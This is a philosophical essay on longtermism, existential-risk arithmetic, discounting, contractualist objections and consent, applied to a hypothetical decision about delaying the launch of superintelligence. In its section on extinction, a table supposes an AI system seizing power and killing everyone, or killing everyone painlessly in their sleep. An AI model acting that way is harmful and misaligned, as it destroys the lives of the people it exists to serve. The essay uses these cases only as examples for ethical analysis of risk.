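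The argument works on any view where a significant part of what matters adds up across people, regardless of when they live, so it doesn't require the full total view. But *Astronomical Waste* already included the exception that Bostrom developed in 2026, which is that speed matters as well as safety if only existing people matter.

### How many people there could be

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, and strong longtermism makes it the chief one. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, defend the strong version by asking what a society should do with money it can spend on anything. They count everything more than about a hundred years away as the far future. For its possible size they use six scenarios:

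| Scenario | Duration in centuries | Lives per century | Future lives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earth only | 10⁴ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |
| Earth only, with digital minds | 10⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | 10⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ |
| Solar System, with digital minds | 10⁷ | 10²³ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10¹¹ | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ |
| Milky Way, with digital minds | 10¹¹ | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁵ |

The first row is based on humanity lasting a million years, about as long as a typical mammal species, with ten billion lives per century. The digital rows are based on the assumption that computers can be conscious and that their experiences matter as much as ours.

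Nobody knows how likely each scenario is, but the expected number of future lives depends almost entirely on the largest scenario that has any real chance. A 0.01% chance of settling the Milky Way contributes 10³² expected lives, while a 50% chance that humanity has no future only halves the total. Greaves and MacAskill consider 10²⁴ a cautious main estimate. They also test 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴, and the 10¹⁴ estimate leaves out space settlement and digital minds.

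They then compare malaria nets, which save a life for about $4,000, with three ways of reducing existential risk. The table shows the expected number of lives saved, or the equivalent, per $100 spent.

| Use of the money | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ | 10¹⁴ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malaria nets, near-term effects only | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
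| Strengthening health systems against pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

Only the AI work beats malaria nets on all three estimates, and it has the weakest evidence behind it. Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe this century and suppose that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent at least 1% of such catastrophes. They admit that no hard data support these figures. When they wrote, the only major foundation focused on the problem spent less than $30 million a year on it. Philanthropic funding for AI safety in 2026 is larger than the $1 billion they imagined, so the next billion dollars would probably achieve less than the first.

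People aren't always obliged to choose the option that does the most good. Greaves and MacAskill argue that they ought to choose one of the best options when a great deal is at stake, the personal sacrifice is modest and the choice violates no serious moral constraint. Most people accept something like this in wartime, when governments ask citizens to give up luxuries and even safety. But the argument covers only some decisions. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney distinguish the minimal form of longtermism that the standard arguments establish from a much broader view, on which the far future should guide many kinds of choices.

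### How later risks shrink the future

Multiplying a cut in today's risk by 10¹⁴ lives assumes that humanity, if it survives the present danger, will last long enough for all those lives to be lived. David Thorstad, a philosopher who has often criticized these calculations, drops that assumption in *High risk, low reward* (2023).

Suppose that each century of human life is worth *v* and that humanity has the same chance *r* of dying out in every century. It gets through one century with probability 1 − *r*, through two with probability (1 − *r*)², and so on. If only completed centuries count, the expected value of the future is

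*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*) / *r*

This is 4*v* if the risk is 20% per century and 999*v* if it is 0.1%.

Now suppose that we cut this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leave all later risks as they are. Humanity's chance of getting through the century rises by *f* × *r*. Getting through it is worth *v* for the century itself plus *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for what may follow, which adds up to *v*/*r*. The gain is therefore

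*f* × *r* × *v*/*r* = *f* × *v*

Halving the risk is worth 0.5*v* whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%, because the risk cancels out of the calculation. When the risk is high, there is more of it to prevent, but if it continues, there is also less future to save.

Half a century of human existence is still an enormous benefit, about five billion lives in a world with ten billion lives per century, but it no longer far outweighs every other good cause. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $1 billion spent on AI safety lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.001 percentage points. If every later century carries a 20% risk, surviving this one gives humanity an expected five more centuries, or 50 billion lives. The $1 billion then saves 500,000 lives in expectation, or one for every $2,000, which is only twice as many lives per dollar as malaria nets save. If later risk is 1% per century,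 the cost falls to $100 per life.

More optimistic assumptions raise the value of reducing risk by less than one might expect. If the value of a century grows in proportion to its distance from today, halving a 20% risk this century gains 2.5*v*. If it grows with the square of that distance, the gain is 22.5*v*. If all centuries have equal value, halving the risk in every one of them would add only 5*v*.

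Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, applies this reasoning to published estimates. Bostrom calculated that lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would save 100 million lives in expectation, because Earth could support 10¹⁶ more people over the next billion years. But for humanity to have even a 1-in-100-million chance of lasting that long, the risk per century must be below about two in a million. No generation can keep the risk that low alone, since each would have to persuade its successors to be just as careful.

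The same correction weakens the case for a well-known biosecurity proposal to spend $250 billion on cutting the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%. One of the original estimates was that this would cost $18 to $50 per year of life saved. Thorstad estimates $35,000 to $100,000 if the spending lowers the risk only in this century and the total risk from all causes is 20% per century. The best global health programmes cost about $100 per year of life saved.

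He also objects that a count of how many people a planet could hold isn't a forecast of how many will live there. Birth rates have fallen below replacement level in most rich countries and many others. If the world settles at 1.66 births per woman, a projection he cites puts all future human births at only 20 to 30 billion, even with no extinction risk. Greaves and MacAskill's lowest estimate is more than 3,000 times higher. Assuming one birth rate for many centuries is hardly more reliable than assuming people will fill the galaxy, but the gap shows how much the estimates depend on assumptions about population growth.

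### Whether the danger will pass

The gain is much larger if the present danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% in every century after it. Halving this century's risk raises the chance of survival by 10 percentage points, and survival is worth *v* + 999*v*, so the gain is 100*v*, compared with 0.5*v* when the 20% risk is permanent.

Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase of the astronomer Carl Sagan. His formula gives the following values for halving this century's risk, if the risk stays at 20% throughout the dangerous period:

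| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk 1% per century | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 century | 10*v* | 100*v* | 1,000*v* |
| 2 centuries | 8*v* | 80*v* | 800*v* |
| 5 centuries | 4.4*v* | 41*v* | 410*v* |
| 10 centuries | 1.8*v* | 14*v* | 135*v* |
| 20 centuries | 0.6*v* | 1.9*v* | 15*v* |

The danger therefore has to be brief as well as temporary. If it lasts for twenty centuries, humanity will probably die out before it ends, whatever anyone does now.

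*High risk, low reward* examines three reasons to expect such a fall in risk. The first is Sagan and Ord's hope that humanity will become wiser as well as more powerful. Thorstad accepts that institutions may improve but sees no reason to expect an improvement large enough to cut risk two-hundredfold. The second reason comes from the economist Leopold Aschenbrenner. In his growth model, people spend more on safety as they get richer, because they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose. Thorstad replies that new technology, rather than consumption, drives the largest risks, and that the model assumes societies spend the ideal amount on safety, which they have never done.

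The third reason is that humanity could settle other planets and so survive the loss of one. This would protect people from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord estimates the total natural risk over the next century at about 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 6 for all existential risks. A colony on Mars would hardly stop a superintelligence that had taken over the Earth.

These criticisms weaken the case for a rapid fall in risk, but a permanent 20% risk per century is also a bold forecast. It implies that humanity has about a 1% chance of lasting another two thousand years. We also don't have to be sure of either forecast. If we give a 10% chance to the fall to 0.1% and a 90% chance to a permanent 20%, halving this century's risk is worth 10.45*v*, nearly all of it from the less likely case. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a blog post, makes this reply and argues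 that the value of the future stays low only if we are almost certain that humanity will never bring the risk close to zero.

Thorstad deliberately leaves out the possibility that an AI system could make civilisation safer by taking charge of it and managing its risks. This omission matters for the invented decision, because a successful launch of superintelligence might end the dangerous period or begin a worse one. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, also argues that the leading arguments for AI risk fail to show that AI systems would seek power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. If he is right, there is less risk to prevent this century. But later centuries would also be safer, which by his formula makes surviving this one more valuable.

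### Discounting money and discounting lives

Governments give less weight to benefits that come later. The usual formula for how fast that weight should fall each year comes from the mathematician and philosopher Frank Ramsey's work on saving in the 1920s:

discount rate = *δ* + *ηg*

Here *δ* is pure time preference, now applied to later people rather than to one's own later years. The growth rate of consumption per person is *g*, and *η* measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer, like γ in Jones's model. If *η* is 1, someone twice as rich benefits half as much from an extra pound. If incomes also grow by 2% a year, an extra pound is worth 2% less for each year later that someone receives it, even if *δ* is zero.

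The *ηg* term is a good reason not to make large sacrifices just to leave rich descendants a little richer. It is not a reason to care less about whether they live or die. If anything, their higher incomes are a reason to give their survival more weight, since people pay more to protect their lives as they get richer. The UK Treasury's guidance reflects this distinction by using a lower discount rate for health and life than for money.

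Many official discount rates also include the chance that nobody will be alive to enjoy the benefit. Nicholas Stern's review of the economics of climate change, which the British government published in 2006, set *δ* at 0.1% a year for this reason alone, which implies an almost 10% chance that humanity dies out within a century. This allowance is a forecast and serves the same purpose as *r* in Thorstad's model. Multiplying future lives by humanity's odds of survival and then discounting for extinction would count the risk twice. A fixed rate is also poorly suited to comparing policies that change those odds.

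The economist William Nordhaus objected that Stern's rate was far below the returns people earn on investments, and he chose values that matched those returns. Stern treated *δ* as a moral question about whether one generation may count for less than another. Preventing $1 million of damage a century from now is worth about $249,000 today at Stern's rate, but only $4,700 at Nordhaus's.

In a survey published in 2018, Moritz Drupp and colleagues questioned about 200 economists who had published on discounting. The table gives the median answer for each quantity separately, next to the values from Stern, Nordhaus and the 2022 edition of the Green Book, the UK Treasury's manual for judging public spending.

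| Source | *δ* | *η* | *g* | Discount rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stern | 0.1%, all for extinction | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% |
| Economists surveyed, median | 0.5% | 1 | 1.6% | 2% |
| UK Green Book, money | 1.5%, of which 1% is for catastrophes | 1 | 2% | 3.5% at first, 1% after 300 years |
| UK Green Book, health and life | 1.5%, of which 1% is for catastrophes | Left out | Left out | 1.5% at first, then lower |

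American agencies don't build their discount rates from this formula. Under guidance from 2003, they were to use both 3% and 7%, based on the returns on government bonds and private investment. The Biden administration replaced these with 2% in 2023, and in January 2025 President Trump ordered a return to the 2003 guidance.

Small differences in the discount rate become enormous over centuries. If a life *t* years away has the weight e^(−*δt*), a life 500 years from now counts for 0.61 of a present one when *δ* is 0.1% a year. At 3%, it counts for about 1 in 3.3 million, so the death of everyone alive in 2526 would matter less than the deaths of 3,000 people today. Hardly anyone accepts this when it is stated in terms of lives. Ramsey called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible".

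Strong longtermism needs a very low *δ*. If the population stays constant, the weights of all future years add up to 1/*δ*, which is equivalent to 1,000 years of present life when *δ* is 0.1% but only 33 years when it is 3%. Greaves and MacAskill call a zero rate "near-essential" to their argument. They say that almost all moral philosophers accept it, but only 38% of the economists in the 2018 survey did.

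The best case for a positive *δ* appeals to partiality. Parents may put their own children first, and perhaps a generation may likewise put its own members first. But this would justify a single drop in weight between people we share our lives with and people we don't, rather than a steady decline over time. Nobody alive today is closer to people born in 2500 than to people born in 2600. Greaves and MacAskill also doubt that plausible forms of partiality would discount the future steeply enough to defeat longtermism.

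### The invented decision with later people included

With the actual number of deaths, the five-year wait costs living people about 130 billion years of life and makes later generations two percentage points more likely. Without discounting, it therefore wins if a successful launch would lead to at least 6.5 trillion further years of life. Bostrom's constant death rate of 2.5% a year raises the cost to about 980 billion years, and the number of later people needed rises with it:

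| Length of later lives | People needed, 310 million deaths during the wait | People needed, 2.5% die each year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70 years | 93 billion | 700 billion |
| 1,400 years | 4.6 billion | 35 billion |

The lower row seems the fairer comparison, because if a superintelligence could give today's people 1,400 years, it could presumably do the same for their descendants. At today's birth rate, 4.6 billion births would take 35 years and 35 billion would take about 265.

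Thorstad estimates that, with ten billion lives per century, a later risk of 1% per century leaves an expected 1 trillion future people, which exceeds all four thresholds. With a later risk of 20% per century, the estimate falls to 40 billion, which exceeds only the thresholds for 1,400-year lives. The projection of 20 to 30 billion births exceeds only the lowest threshold.

But a permanent risk of 20% per century would threaten living people too. They could expect to live about 340 years after a successful launch, instead of 1,400. With the actual number of deaths, they would live for about 305 years on average whether the authority launched now or waited. Because waiting would barely shorten their lives, 40 billion later people with ordinary lives would be enough to justify it. A dangerous future therefore weakens the case for rushing towards very long lives as well as the case for protecting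 later generations.

Discounting has a similar double effect. The next table gives amounts in billions of discounted years of life, assuming that 132 million people are born every year after a successful launch, each lives for 70 years, and humanity never dies out.

| Pure time preference | Lost by living people if the authority waits, 310 million deaths | Lost by living people, 2.5% die each year | Gained by later people |
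| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 52 | 403 | 178 |
| 1% | 5 | 60 | 13 |
| 3% | About 0 | 18 | 3 |

Waiting comes out better at every discount rate in the table if we use the actual number of deaths, but launching now does if we assume a constant death rate. The number of people who would die during a five-year wait therefore matters more here than a thirtyfold difference in the discount rate. But if later people also lived for 1,400 years, waiting would come out better at a 0.1% discount rate under either assumption about deaths.

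An authority can therefore choose the five-year wait without assuming that people will settle galaxies or that digital minds will exist. The number of future lives matters much more for longer delays. About 62 million people die in each further year of waiting, before they can benefit from a launch. If success would lead to 1 trillion later lives of 70 years, cutting the risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of about ten years. With 100 trillion such lives, it justifies about nine centuries. Bostrom's figure of a ten-million-year delay requires a future on the scale of galaxies.

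### Tiny probabilities

Suppose you can save a thousand people for certain, or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a thousand times as many people on average, but it will almost certainly save nobody. Greaves and MacAskill use this example to test their argument for strong longtermism. Philosophers call it fanaticism to give up a sure benefit for a tiny chance of another whenever the possible benefit is large enough. They regard reliance on fanaticism as one of the most plausible ways the argument might fail.

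Refusing such gambles has a drawback, which Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas illustrate with a long series of bets that starts with a certain good and ends with a minute chance of an enormous one. Each bet is only slightly less likely to succeed than the one before but has a far larger prize, so each step looks sensible on its own. Anyone who wants to avoid the last bet has to stop at some step and hold that no increase in the prize, however large, could make up for a tiny drop in its probability.

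For governments, the probabilities may not be small enough to raise the problem of fanaticism. Greaves and MacAskill put the chance that $1 billion averts an AI catastrophe at 1 in 100,000 or more, which is higher than the one-in-a-million risks people wear helmets and seat belts to avoid. A donor who gives $10,000 towards the $1 billion has a 1-in-10-billion chance of making the difference, and they are less confident about this case. The authority in the invented decision changes everyone's odds by 1 in 50, which is too large for its choice to count as fanatical.

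Estimates of how many people will live in the future can also depend on small probabilities. Most of the 10²⁴ lives in Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate come from futures in space that may be very unlikely. If those futures are left out, asteroid detection and pandemic preparedness both do worse than malaria nets. Someone who ignores remote possibilities can still accept Greaves and MacAskill's case for work on AI, but only by trusting their guess about how much $1 billion would achieve.

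### Effects nobody can foresee

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney asks whether, as we look further ahead, our ability to predict the future shrinks faster than the amount at stake grows. The record of forecasting is discouraging. In Philip Tetlock's long study of political experts, the accuracy of their forecasts fell most of the way to chance within five years. Hardly anyone has ever correctly predicted the effects of their own actions even a few centuries ahead.

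An action can escape this problem if it moves the world into a lasting state. Tarsney argues that such an action has great value only if the state is much better than the alternative, we can make it more likely, and both the state and the alternative tend to persist. Extinction is the most persistent state, because humans won't evolve a second time. Survival is less secure, and if humanity escapes one catastrophe but dies in another soon afterwards, the first escape will have made little difference to the far future.

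Tarsney tests this with a model in which humanity starts to settle the stars after a thousand years and spreads at a tenth of the speed of light. He compares $1 million spent on making humanity more likely to survive those thousand years with $1 million that buys 10,000 healthy years of life now. By Thorstad's account, reducing extinction risk is the better use of the money if the later risk of extinction is below about 1.3% per century. Thorstad then supposes that settlers take a thousand years to fill each new planet before moving on, and the limit drops to about 0.15%. Tarsney concludes that longtermism looks robust for anyone who simply maximises expected value, but that on some plausible views of the world its advantage depends on tiny chances of enormous benefits.

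A different worry is that our actions have important effects we can't guess at. Even a trip to the shops, by changing the traffic, can change who is born centuries later. Greaves and MacAskill reply that such effects are as likely to be good as bad, so they cancel out in expectation. A programme designed to make AI safer is different because it is more likely to work than to backfire.

That reply is weaker where an effort could plausibly do harm, as safety research would if it sped up AI development. Greaves and MacAskill imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages, who might have tried to improve the distant future by spreading Christianity, perhaps by force, and wouldn't have thought of promoting science. They answer that we can only act on the best estimates we have. Thorstad is more pessimistic because of the corrections he had to make. He suggests that if experts overlooked later risks and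 falling birth rates, they have probably overlooked other things of similar importance.

The most serious unknown in the hypothetical decision is whether later lives would be good. The authority will find out within a few years whether its launch has killed everyone, but not how the survivors' descendants will live over the following ten thousand. If it expected those lives to contain more misery than happiness, the two-percentage-point gain in survival odds from waiting would be a reason not to wait. More research could still be worth the delay if it made the future better as well as more likely.

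## Checking what each individual could reasonably object to

Bostrom calculates life expectancies and longtermists count future lives, but both add up gains and losses across people, so a small benefit to enough people can outweigh a disaster for a few. Some philosophers think we shouldn't decide this way, even when the sum is correct. In *Longtermism and aggregation*, Curran (2025) imagines a driverless train heading for an unconscious man on the track. A bystander can stop it, but this will make every passenger late. It seems clear that the bystander must stop the train however many passengers it carries, even though with enough of them the combined inconvenience may add up to more harm than one death.

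One explanation is that nobody suffers the combined inconvenience. Each passenger loses a few minutes, while the man loses his life. Weighing his death against a large number of missed appointments also seems disrespectful to him, because it doesn't take seriously how much he has to lose.

T. M. Scanlon built a moral theory, contractualism, on the idea that we should be able to justify our actions to each person they affect. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he holds that an act is wrong if every principle that would permit it could reasonably be rejected by at least one person. People may object only to what a principle would do to them, so no one can object that it lowers the world's total well-being. We also have to compare objections one at a time. The man on the track has a stronger objection than any single passenger, and the passengers can't pool theirs. When every option faces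 some objection, we should choose the option whose strongest objection is weakest.

The number of people affected can still matter when their objections are equally strong. Contractualists generally accept that we may, and perhaps must, save two strangers rather than one. They can therefore agree with Parfit that a war that kills everyone is worse than one that leaves 1% alive, but only because of the extra deaths, not the lost future.

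Scanlon now has doubts about the theory. In *Contractualism and Intuitionism* (2025), he still finds it appealing that morality should rest on what we can justify to others, but writes that his own contributions, including this specific theory, "may well have been mistakes".

### Who could object to extinction

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns applies contractualism to the end of humanity in *What's wrong with human extinction?* (2017). She considers four reasons why extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end civilisation and rational life, bring pain or death to existing people, and cause psychological trauma. She argues that only the last two give anyone grounds to object.

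Finneron-Burns argues that wronging someone means failing to take their interests into account. If we don't create a person, nobody bears a burden as a result, so we owe nobody a justification. The loss of civilisation is not in itself grounds for an objection either, because civilisation's value is impersonal. A scientist might be devastated to learn that all of science would soon be forgotten, but she counts that as a psychological harm to the scientist.

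On this view, the wrongness of extinction depends on how it happens:

| How humanity ends | Deaths and pain | Psychological trauma |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An AI system seizes power and kills everyone over several months | Everyone alive can object | Everyone who sees it coming or outlives their family can object |
| An AI system kills everyone painlessly in their sleep | Everyone alive can object to losing the rest of their life | Nobody can object, if there was no warning |
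| Everyone freely decides not to have children | Nobody dies early, but the last people may lack food and care | Some of the last people may find their situation hard to bear |

The painless killing is nearly as wrong as the violent one, because a premature death is a serious loss even without fear or pain. Universal childlessness is much easier to defend. Anyone forced to bear and raise a child would have a very strong objection to a principle that required people to have children. The last generation could complain of growing old without younger people to nurse them, but capable machines might be able to do the nursing. If so, humanity could die out in this way without wronging anyone.

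Many people will take that result as a sign that contractualism leaves something out. A contractualist can answer that the theory covers only what people owe one another, so the voluntary end of humanity could be a great pity without wronging anyone.

### Whether possible people could object

Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, argue that contractualism doesn't require us to ignore people who would never be born. They rely on Parfit's later claim that existing can be good for someone without being better for them than never existing. In their view, Finneron-Burns wrongly assumes that people's only interest is in avoiding burdens. People also have an interest in receiving benefits, so letting humanity die out ignores the interests of those who would otherwise be alive and glad of it.

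Finneron-Burns also argues that existence can't be an interest, because people have to exist before they can have interests. Beard and Kaczmarek reply with the case of a child whose life would be worse than nothing. They suspect she would agree that creating this child wrongs them. If so, a person's claim depends on the kind of life they would have, and a good life should be able to ground a claim just as a bad one can.

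If possible people can object, it is harder to limit how many objections there could be. Every combination of a sperm and an egg is a possible person, and even a couple who had as many children as they could would leave almost all of their possible children uncreated. If each possible person had a full claim to exist, we would act wrongly whatever we did. Beard and Kaczmarek therefore suggest that possible people have "existential" claims of a different kind, and that the claims of people who exist anyway take priority over them.

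It is hard to find a workable degree of priority for existing people. If a possible person's 80 good years counted for a hundredth of the same benefit to an existing person, they would still count as much as almost ten months of an existing person's life, which is more than many couples would give up by having another child. To avoid a duty to have children, we would have to make existential claims far weaker than this, or count them only when no existing person has anything at stake. But living people have a great deal at stake in every decision about superintelligence, so existential claims would hardly ever make a difference.

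Comparing objections one at a time also prevents possible people from combining theirs. A trillion weak claims to exist are no stronger than one, except to break a tie. So even if possible people have claims, contractualism does not produce the enormous totals that make extinction overwhelmingly important for longtermists. Beard and Kaczmarek concede that their arguments couldn't force a contractualist to change their mind. But the arguments do show that someone who excludes possible people needs a reason beyond contractualism itself.

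### Judging a risk beforehand or afterwards

Decisions about existential risk usually change people's chances of dying rather than settling who dies. Suppose a safety measure cuts everyone's risk of death by one in a million. If we judge it *ex ante*, by each person's prospects beforehand, someone with 40 years left has only a tiny claim to it, because it gives them about 21 extra minutes of life on average. But across 8.2 billion people, the measure saves about 8,200 lives on average. If we judge it *ex post*, by what happens to people afterwards, those 8,200 people have the strongest possible claim, because they would have died without it.

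Johann Frick, who also defends the procreation asymmetry, thinks contractualists should judge risks beforehand. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) explains this view with Frick's example of a virus that will kill a million children unless we give them one of three vaccines.

| Vaccine | What it does | Strongest objection beforehand | Strongest objection afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
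| 1 | Saves every child but paralyses one of each child's legs | A paralysed leg | A paralysed leg |
| 2 | Has a separate 0.1% chance of failing for each child | A 0.1% risk of death | Death |
| 3 | Fails for 1,000 children whose names we know | Death | Death |

On the ex ante view we should choose Vaccine 2. The ex post view supports Vaccine 1 instead, because some child will almost certainly die if we choose Vaccine 2. Frick asks us to think about one child, Ann. If a healthy life is worth 10 to her and a life with a paralysed leg is worth 8, Vaccine 2 has an expected value of 9.99, so it is the best choice for her and, by the same reasoning, for every other child. We could tell the parents of a child who died that we had done what was best for that child on the evidence we had. According to Rüger, Scanlon originally reasoned ex post but later changed his position and credited Frick.

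The ex post view also seems to forbid too much. Someone will almost certainly die on a new road eventually, and the road saves most drivers only a few minutes. Fried (2012), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, argues that such principles, applied to ordinary activities that carry some risk for others, "would rule out all action".

Rüger thinks the ex ante view fails too. He imagines a villain who has locked 26 hostages in glass boxes, 25 of them made of extra-heavy glass. We must let him shoot either at the box of ordinary glass, which will kill the hostage inside, or at the other 25, which will disfigure those hostages but leave them otherwise well, at 9.5 on the same scale. If we can see that one hostage, Zeta, is in the ordinary box, contractualism requires us to save her. Now suppose the boxes are opaque, so that any hostage could be in the ordinary one. Letting the villain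 kill that person gives each hostage an expected 9.62, while saving that person gives each of them 9.52. On the ex ante view, we should now allow the killing. Rüger can't see why opaque glass should matter, and he concludes that the ex ante view lets many small harms outweigh a death after all.

### Curran's argument against longtermism

Curran argues that someone who refuses to add up harms should reject most longtermist projects, however they judge risk. She assumes for the sake of argument that future people have the same kind of claims as we do, so her conclusion doesn't depend on the non-identity problem.

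In her example, a philanthropist named Arthur can either pay to treat ten patients who will otherwise die or fund research on AI security. A country of 100 million people faces a one-in-a-million risk of an AI catastrophe that would kill them all, and the research would halve that risk. This would save 50 lives on average, but each citizen's risk would fall by only one in two million, while treatment would take each patient from certain death to almost certain survival. If we judge people's claims before knowing whether the catastrophe will happen, the patients have by far the stronger ones.

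Curran argues that the ex post view would favour the research only if each citizen faced a separate risk. The research would then save about 50 people, and 50 deaths are worse than ten. But an AI catastrophe kills everyone or nobody, so there is no outcome in which the research saves 50 people. Instead, 100 million people each have a claim against death, and each claim counts for one two-millionth of its full strength because the research reduces the risk by that much. Arthur couldn't tell the patients that he let them die to save others, because he would be almost certain that the research would save nobody.

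Many philosophers let several people's lesser claims together outweigh one person's greater claim, provided the lesser claims are serious enough. They would save ten people from quadriplegia rather than one person from death. To decide when a lesser claim counts, Curran adapts an idea from Alex Voorhoeve and asks whether a person would be permitted to refuse to bear the lesser loss to save someone else from the greater one. Suppose Harry sees a child choking on the other side of a fairly dangerous road. Most people would say that he must cross, despite the tiny risk of death. By this test, his risk does not count against the child's life, and neither do the risks faced by Arthur's 100 million.

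One could count all claims against death and then discount each one by how unlikely the death is. Curran objects that this would require us to reject a flight path that saved many people time if it created any risk, however small, of a plane falling on the only inhabitant of a remote island.

Curran's conclusion also seems to threaten ordinary disaster prevention. In *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People*, she considers a volcano with a 0.05% chance of killing a city of 10 million. The same money could pay for engineers to remove the danger or for doctors to save one dying man, Donald. The engineering would save 5,000 lives on average, but each resident's claim is tiny, so contractualism seems to require us to save Donald. She admits that this is hard to accept.

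Curran's answer is to judge whole programmes. A government that builds earthquake-resistant housing and plans evacuations in many places can be almost sure of saving lives eventually, even if any single project will probably save none. She thinks this defence fails for work on the far future, because each project changes the odds so little that we would need an impractical number of them to be similarly sure. Curran points out two weaknesses in her answer. It doesn't cover a programme with only a 70% chance of saving anyone, unless we allow some adding up, and it could justify a useless project simply because it belonged to a successful programme.

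Some long-term projects are compatible with her argument because they are likely to work. Her simplest example is leaving money in trust for later generations. Speeding up progress might also help, though bringing it forward by five years would probably do little for any one person.

In *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, Floris (2026) defends distant generations without relying on total well-being. He argues that future people already have moral status as "expected persons" and therefore have some rights against us now. This could help people we can confidently expect to exist. It is less obvious that anyone could have a right that we prevent extinction when their existence depends on whether we do.

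Curran's argument is strongest against donors who make tiny changes to the odds. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $1 billion of AI safety work has about a 1-in-100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe, so each person's claim to it is weak. Each person has a much stronger claim on an authority that can cut everyone's risk by two percentage points. Harry would surely be permitted to stay on his side of the road if crossing carried a 1-in-50 chance of death. Under Curran's test, claims of that size can count against a death, and together they amount to 164 million lives saved in expectation.

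Someone who refused to add up different people's objections at all would have to save one person for certain rather than cut everyone's risk by two percentage points. I think that would be a reason to abandon the theory, but a contractualist can avoid it by allowing some adding up. Curran ends by suggesting that perhaps no theory can consistently both protect the man on the track and let us deal with catastrophic risks.

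### Asking for consent

People can also object to being put at risk without being asked. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, compares AI companies to a taxi driver who wants to jump an opening bridge, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. The driver asks his passengers first, whereas the companies have not asked the eight billion people whose lives they may be risking.

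In medicine, informed consent gives each patient the right to refuse. If everyone on Earth had that right over new technology, a single refusal could stop any project that affected the whole world. Häggström cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who thinks anything less should not be called informed consent, because it leaves people unable to opt out. Häggström therefore asks for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it.

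In his criticism of Bostrom, Häggström asks for agreement from "a solid majority of the world's population" before anyone builds superintelligence, but he doesn't give a percentage. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* quotes a public statement from late 2025, signed by tens of thousands of people, that calls for a ban until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in," also without giving a percentage.

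If a launch went ahead with 51% in favour, about 4 billion people would face a risk of death that they had not accepted. With 90% in favour, 820 million still would. A high threshold makes sense because a launch is irreversible, whereas voters who refuse one can change their minds the following year, although the refusal is also irreversible for anyone who dies that year.

Any threshold of agreement is harder to reach if children count toward the population but only adults can agree. About three in ten people are under 18, so a majority of the whole population would require about 71% of adults, and two-thirds would require about 95%. Parents could decide for their children, as they do in hospitals. But a parent who is seriously ill may want an early launch when a healthy child would be safer waiting, so a child might need an independent representative.

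Later generations can't vote or appoint anyone to vote for them. Contractualism has an advantage here because we can consider what a person could reasonably reject without that person being present. The danger is that those in charge will imagine whatever answer suits them. Living people can correct such mistakes about their own wishes, so those in charge have little excuse for not asking them.

Consenting to one launch also doesn't mean consenting to a series of them. Häggström discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who would accept up to a 2% risk of extinction for the benefits of AI. If companies accepted a 2% risk with each new system, the total chance of extinction would pass 50% after 35 releases.

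### Objections to launching now and to waiting

Suppose a successful launch in the invented decision would give people 1,400 years of life. A patient with one year left would lose 1,259 expected years if the authority waited, while a healthy 20-year-old would lose 28 expected years if it launched now. If we compare one patient's objection with one 20-year-old's, the authority should launch now, even though most people would be better off if it waited.

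The patient's objection holds even if the cure is unlikely. If success had only a 1% chance of leading to such long lives, the patient would still gain about 12 years from an immediate launch, while a 20-year-old with 60 years left would gain about two from waiting.

But this comparison treats killing people as no worse than failing to cure them. Few of us would let a doctor expose a healthy bystander to a 2% risk of death, without asking, to give a dying patient a 90% chance of recovery. Anyone who would forbid this must think that killing matters more than 45 times as much as failing to save. That weighting also makes the 20-year-old's objection stronger than the patient's.

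Waiting doesn't fully answer the 20-year-old's objection, because they would still face an 8% risk of death from the later launch. Someone who thinks it is wrong to impose such risks without permission should oppose both launches until people agree to one. Frick's reasoning about Ann instead supports allowing a launch without permission, because under Bostrom's assumptions even an immediate launch gives everyone a longer life on average than no launch. The disagreement is about whether the authority may act on its own estimate of what is good for people or must ask them first.

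The ex ante view also makes the answer depend on what people know about themselves. If nobody knew their age or health, everyone could expect about 16 more years from an immediate launch than from waiting, so nobody would have grounds to prefer the delay. Once people learn their ages, most of them have grounds to prefer it. As with the opaque boxes, this information doesn't change who would live or die.

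If a successful launch doesn't lengthen life, the conflict disappears, because nobody has an objection to the delay on grounds of survival.

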